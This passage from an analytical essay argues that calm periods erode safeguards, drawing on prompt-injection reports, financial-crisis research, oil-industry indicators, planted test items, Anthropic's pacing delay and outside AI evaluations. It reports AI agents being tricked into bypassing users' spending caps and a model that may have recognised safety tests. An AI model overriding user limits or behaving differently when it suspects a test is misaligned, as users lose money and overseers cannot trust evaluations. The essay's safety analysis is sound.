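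The cost of an attempt can also fall. If criminals develop a tool that cuts it to $1, an agent that controls more than $1,000 becomes worth attacking, even if its owner has changed nothing. Underhill (2026) reported in August that criminals were developing such tools, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Several other reports from the second half of 2026 bear on the argument:

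- In July, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. These were demonstrations.
- In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) described tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale. Nine of the ten advanced models they tested bypassed policies set by the user in order to lift spending caps.
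- The same month, India's cybersecurity agency warned of unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, as reported in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers seem to have used AI as a tool, which is different from hijacking a company's own agent.
- In December, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's measures against abuse.

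These reports support Rehberger's view that agents remain vulnerable. The spending-cap result is especially relevant because a company might rely on such a cap to justify giving agents wider access. The Alibaba case shows that agents can encounter hidden requests for data from an established business as well as from criminals. But the reports do not establish how much money anyone has lost through prompt injection. Willison's remark about the lack of headline-grabbing losses dates from December 2025 and may no longer hold.

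Mick McNeil, the chief executive of Deliverance AI, which sells agents, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). McNeil has a commercial interest in telling banks that they remain responsible for their agents. Even so, a bank that hears such a warning from its supplier can hardly treat a year without incidents as proof that the supplier's filters work.

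Rehberger's argument is weaker on companies' motives. Companies may give agents more access because the agents have become more useful, because competitors do the same, or because the companies have limited the damage an attack could do. The finding that experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions individually is consistent with all of these explanations. A lack of losses can also be informative if a company can show that many people have seriously tried to hijack its agent and failed.

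### Which parts of the loop the cases document

The table compares the evidence that each case offers for the five steps of the loop.

| Step | Uber | ChatGPT update | Hugging Face break-in | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm stays low | Disputed: Miller reported far more damage than the incident list suggests | Partly: good results before release | Partly: no major disruption until July 4 | Willison's view in 2025 |
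| Indicator flattens | Not shown: a total, with no trend | Not shown: results for one update | Not shown: warnings kept coming | Not shown: no reliable count |
| People take it as proof | Not shown: Uber wanted to run more cars | Yes: OpenAI cited users' positive reactions | Not shown: reasons for the June decision unknown | Rehberger's claim, without data |
| Safeguards weaken or fall behind | Yes: one operator instead of two | Yes: no sycophancy test as personal use grew | Yes: weaker protection in internal tests | Probable, but hard to measure |
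| Risk rises before the indicator | Likely, but nobody measured it | Yes: users liked a worse model | Yes: misbehaviour rose during training | Unclear |

The evidence is strongest for the fourth step. Investigators can establish fairly easily that a second operator left the car or that a company had no test for a particular fault. They have much more trouble showing that somebody relied on a flat indicator.

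None of the cases documents the whole loop. Only the ChatGPT case clearly documents the third step, and it involved favourable results for a single update, not a long quiet period. The whole loop may be less common than the theory suggests, or its middle steps may leave few traces. If Uber had recorded in 2017 why it thought one operator was enough, investigators could have checked whether the reason was the new tablet, the need for more cars or the 50,000 trips.

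## Rules that keep safeguards in place during quiet periods

Accident reports rarely show whether a quiet period led anyone to take more risk. The evidence from finance is better, because economists can compare dozens of countries over two centuries. Financial regulators have also designed a rule to counter the effect.

### Calm markets and later crises

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of stability make an economy more fragile. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) divides borrowers into three groups by how they can pay their debts. Suppose a company has $100,000 a year for debt payments. If it owes $60,000 in interest and $30,000 in repayments, it can pay both, which Minsky calls hedge finance. If the interest rises to $90,000, the company can still pay that but must take out a new loan to repay the old one, which is speculative finance. If the interest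 is $110,000, the company must borrow or sell assets just to pay it, which is Ponzi finance.

Minsky claimed that during prolonged prosperity an economy moves from mostly hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance. If the authorities then tighten monetary policy to fight inflation, speculative borrowers become Ponzi borrowers. Many have to sell assets at once, and prices may collapse. The economy can therefore produce a crisis without an outside shock. The paper is a short theoretical argument and does not measure the effect.

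In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) tested the idea using volatility, which is how much share prices move up and down. They calculated it from monthly prices in 60 countries, going back as far as 1800, and compared each country's volatility in a given year with its long-run trend. They estimated the trend without using later data, so a year counted as calm only by the standards of its time.

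Danielsson and colleagues found that long periods of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not once they controlled for factors such as inflation and government debt. For each 1% that volatility averaged below its trend over the previous five years, the probability of a crisis rose by 1.01%. The effect was smaller over one year (0.64%) and over ten (0.84%). They suggest that people need several calm years to become bolder, but eventually regard calm as normal and stop adding risk.

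More recent data also supports Minsky's mechanism. After calm periods, lending rose further above its trend, and so did leverage, the ratio of financial institutions' assets to their own capital. One reason may be that many institutions use volatility to decide how much they can safely hold:

largest position = risk limit / volatility

A bank with a risk limit of $10 million can hold $50 million of shares when volatility is 20%, and $100 million when volatility falls to 10%. If the bank buys the extra shares and volatility then returns to 20%, it carries twice the risk its limit allows, although nobody changed the limit. An AI company that gave its agents more freedom whenever their incident rate fell would have the same problem.

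Danielsson and colleagues found no link before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less to most economies, and none in a sample of 24 countries between 1967 and 2006. Calm markets and heavy borrowing could have a common cause, such as cheap credit, though the result held when they controlled for interest rates and the amount of credit. The finding is still much better evidence than a collection of disasters, because the data includes calm periods that ended without a crisis.

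### A buffer that grows in good times

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced the *countercyclical capital buffer*. It is extra capital that banks must hold when lending has grown unusually fast, so that they can absorb losses later. The usual trigger is the credit gap, the number of percentage points by which a country's ratio of credit to GDP exceeds its long-run trend. The Committee's guide sets the buffer at zero up to a gap of 2 points and at 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets from 10 points. In between,

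buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%, or $1.25 billion for a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets.

Other industries could use a similar trigger. Banks must add protection when they lend more, even if hardly anyone is defaulting. The retailer could similarly require staff to check more of its agent's replies whenever the agent handles more conversations or gains new powers, even if complaints stay at six a month.

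The rule for releasing the buffer would be a poor model for AI. Regulators normally give banks up to a year's notice before raising the buffer, and they can cut it immediately so that banks can use the money when losses arrive. But a safeguard that prevents harm, such as a filter against cyberattacks, is needed most once attacks begin.

Regulators have also used the buffer less than its designers hoped. The formula is only a guide, so officials have to choose to impose a cost on banks while everything looks fine. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, most countries had a buffer of zero and nothing to release. Britain cut its buffer from 1% to zero, but the United States had never raised its own above zero. Britain has since adopted 2% as its normal rate, so that banks have some protection even if officials fail to notice a boom. The benefit of the 2020 cuts is hard to measure because governments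 were also supporting borrowers directly.

### Indicators that move before an accident

The oil industry took a different approach after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, where falling injury rates had hidden serious dangers. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade body, published RP 754, a standard that sorts process-safety indicators into four tiers. The table adds a rough equivalent for the retailer's agent.

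| Tier | What a plant counts | What the retailer could count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of hazardous material with serious consequences | Leaks of customer data that cause harm |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Leaks of customer data that cause no harm |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a relief valve having to open | Attempts to obtain customer data that a filter blocks |
| 4 | Weak operating discipline, such as overdue inspections | Reviews that staff skip and security tests that are overdue |

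The lower tiers can give a warning because they count events that happen far more often than accidents. Suppose pressure in a tank requires a relief valve to open four times a year, and the valve fails once in every 100 attempts. The plant should expect an accident every 25 years. If worn equipment raises the number of times the valve must open to 12 a year, the plant should expect one about every eight years. Managers would still have an 89% chance of seeing no accidents in the next year, but if they counted valve openings, they would see the number triple.

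These indicators have weaknesses too. Plants choose many of their own third- and fourth-tier measures, so outsiders can't easily compare plants. A manager can reduce the number of overdue inspections by having staff rush through them. Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to show that a plant's fourth-tier scores predict its own accidents, though in the American mining data, events without injury slightly helped predict deaths.

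### Planted mistakes

Airport security tests whether screeners are still paying attention. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags, then tells the screener that the weapon was artificial. This makes targets less rare, so screeners should be less likely to miss them. Managers can also see what share of the planted weapons their staff catch.

The retailer could plant realistic but fake dangerous replies among those its staff review. Suppose the staff read 10,000 replies a month and flag eight real dangerous ones. If they also catch 160 of 200 planted replies, their catch rate is about 80%, so there were probably about ten real dangerous replies. If they flag eight again the next month but catch only 80 of 200 planted replies, the estimate doubles to 20. The number of real replies flagged is unchanged, but the planted replies show that the reviewers have become less reliable.

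This method avoids the problem of an AI agent behaving better when it recognises a test, because the agent never sees the planted records. Human reviewers and AI models that review transcripts may still learn to recognise them. The method also measures only failures that somebody has thought to plant, so a team that caught every false refund could still miss a new kind of fraud.

### Deciding in advance what can loosen a safeguard

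Some rules make a safeguard harder to loosen than to tighten, which made sense for the city in the epidemic example. For an AI system, loosening and tightening may also need different kinds of evidence. An unexpected leak could justify the retailer adding a check, but removing one should require evidence about what would happen without it.

A rule that sets a higher standard for loosening a safeguard than for tightening it is harder to justify when the safeguard itself does serious harm, as prolonged school closures did. If tightening and loosening do similar harm, the higher standard may only keep a mistaken safeguard in place.

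A related rule keeps a safeguard by default until someone shows that it is unnecessary. Medicine regulators similarly require a company to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The default matters most when evidence is ambiguous. Claude Opus 5.5's clean result in the UK institute's scenarios is ambiguous because the model may have recognised the tests. That result might be enough to remove a safeguard if keeping it required proof of danger, but if removing it required proof of safety, Anthropic would first have to find out how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

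*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations in practice move the burden of proof away from AI companies. It cites experts' wide disagreement about how to make advanced AI safe as a reason for caution. The objection applies to any system in which a company may release a model unless an evaluator finds a danger. It would be weaker if an inconclusive evaluation also stopped the release.

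Exemptions can weaken even a strict default, as NASA's waivers for the shuttle's seals did. American airlines follow a stricter practice. They can fly with some broken equipment, but must repair it within a fixed period, such as three or ten days, depending on the item. The retailer could raise its refund limit for the Christmas rush and have the software restore the old limit on January 10. People may still renew such exemptions out of habit, so a renewal should require new evidence and a signature from someone outside the team that benefits.

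Whoever decides on requests to relax a safeguard needs the power to refuse them. After NASA lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, investigators recommended an independent engineering authority that would control all waivers of technical requirements. Independence helps protect such decisions from the pressure of launch schedules and sales targets, but an independent body may still fail to act. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

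### Releasing a model in stages

AI companies can apply several of these rules by releasing a model to a small group first and requiring new evidence before each expansion. OpenAI's existing reviews between stages are a version of this. The size of each step matters as much as the number of steps. If a model completes *n* runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on its failure rate. If the next stage has *k* times as many runs, the number of failures to expect there could be as high as

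(3/*n*) × *kn* = 3*k*

A tenfold expansion could therefore bring up to about 30 failures after a first stage with none, and a thousandfold expansion up to about 3,000. The bound depends on the size of the expansion, not on how long the first stage lasted. A company could accept a fairly large expansion for errors such as wrong delivery dates, but for failures that could kill people it would need evidence from sources other than use.

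Each stage of deployment should also test for problems that the previous stage could not. Employees who use a model at work may discover that it ignores instructions on long tasks, but they are unlikely to attack it as criminals would. Another month of internal use would therefore add little to the case for releasing it to the public.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a delay at another point, before a new model helps build its successor. The concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law based on five principles, including this delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains the other four. Companies would assess risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally. Government or licensed testers could block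 releases and internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Capability thresholds would stop any model whose safety and security had not kept pace with its capabilities.

Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which safety and security research can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) links the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

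The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day period is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines a dangerous burst of self-improvement that takes six generations of models. Six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Either delay could be shorter in practice, because older models could continue the research during the waits.

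The waiting period has an advantage over the reactions to the Hugging Face break-in because a new model triggers it, even if nothing has gone wrong. But it ends automatically after two weeks, and Anthropic may then use the model for research even if no one has learned whether it is safe. The rule would protect better against complacency if the end of the wait depended on specified test results.

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. It will wait longer if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, though this is a loose condition. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work.

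Amodei said no incident had caused the training delay. This is some evidence that a company can tighten its safeguards before it suffers harm, although the year had not been quiet for the industry. Anthropic had also recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and METR had found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The company will still decide itself whether its progress by January is good enough.

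### Rules that apply to every company

A shared threshold would reduce a careful company's fear of losing ground to a careless one. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for governments to set common standards for when to slow or stop development. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says meeting these standards should take priority over making models more capable. He also announced OpenAI's support for a California bill to designate independent safety assessors and another to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and said it reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

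OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further by proposing a starting point for shared safety standards and arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would need a common measure of capability. According to Parekh, Amodei has credited OpenAI with proposing one based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This might make general progress easier to compare, but two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to carry out a cyberattack.

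Earlier proposals leave much undecided. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation explained how federal law would override state law much more fully than how anyone would measure risks, define thresholds or assess companies. A week after that plan, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent tests and government power to block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's rules would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. These figures are easy to check, but they only determine who must take the tests and don't set a standard for passing them.

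The companies might also create their own standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed one that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had suggested a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. In a September letter, New York lawmakers wanted the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify, but said it should not replace government action (New York State Assembly, 2026).

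An industry body could probably start sooner than a new regulator and would have access to people who understand the technology, but it could also set standards that suit its members. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A leading company might gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. The rule could still be right, but that possible gain is a good reason for someone else to set the thresholds.

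### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside testers can find a danger without changing what a company does. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, gives the best evidence on this so far. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, identified 1,120 findings about advanced models, and judged that 179 of them showed a significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

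For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, they found none. Of a larger group of 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, and only one of these led to binding action.

Companies may have acted on some of the findings behind the 86% figure. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, or may find the same problem itself and not credit the outside tester. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it fixed the problem quietly or left it alone. Regulators or customers who feel more confident because outside testing exists may be relying on a safeguard that changes very little.

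Outside testing also makes up a minority of the published evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had carried out 68% of them internally. Some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to embarrass it, though the payments don't prove bias.

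Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix the problems. Several proposals try to prevent this:

- *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would send the full findings to the company and to the body that oversees the evaluators. The company would then have a defined opportunity to correct each problem or dispute it with reasons.
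- *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes limits, similar to ones Amodei has proposed, on what a company could remove from a public report. It could withhold commercial secrets, for example, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Evaluators could also publish any disagreement that remained.

A deadline for replies would be the most direct way to address the gap that the Belfer Center found, because silence would be a visible breach. But a deadline would not force a company to hold back a dangerous model. The evaluator or a regulator would need the power to block its release.

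### Costs, false alarms and gaming

All these rules take money and time, and their benefit is hard to see when they work. Amodei describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can also postpone useful products, including ones that improve security. But part of the disadvantage to a single company comes from rivals moving ahead, and a rule that binds all of them would reduce that part. A company can also use some of the time immediately. Anthropic says the delay allowed it to move staff to security work and helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

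False alarms are unavoidable when the danger is rare, and they can be common even with a good indicator. The indicator in the volatility study rates a year as riskier if it follows a calm spell. When comparing a crisis year with an ordinary one, it ranked the crisis year as riskier 76% of the time. Suppose crises begin in 3% of years, and a warning based on low volatility is issued before 70% of them but also in 30% of ordinary years. Over 1,000 years there would be 21 correct warnings and 291 false ones, so only about 7% of warnings would come before a crisis.

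Such a warning can justify a minor precaution but not a drastic one. Asking banks to hold slightly more capital may be worthwhile even if 93% of the warnings are false, but closing the banks would not be. An AI company could likewise review more transcripts after a weak signal and halt training only on stronger evidence. It can also choose a less sensitive alarm. If the retailer tightened its checks whenever complaints rose above six, chance alone would trigger the rule in about 39% of months. If it waited for 12 complaints, that would fall to about 2%.

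Rules that never loosen also create a problem, because staff who see no purpose in an old check may start to ignore it, and then ignore useful ones too. A company can reduce this risk by writing down, when it introduces a safeguard, what evidence would justify removing it. The retailer might agree in advance to raise its refund limit if hired attackers fail to defraud the agent and a small trial finds no fraud. People who dislike the limit then have a reason to produce evidence instead of waiting for enough quiet months.

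People will also try to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. A developer could stop training a model just below 10²⁵ operations, or describe a new model as too small an advance to trigger a waiting period. A regulator can make this harder by using several measures at once and letting evaluators inspect the original records. Legal liability would also help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from claims for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that met every requirement would then still have a financial reason to look for dangers the requirements missed.
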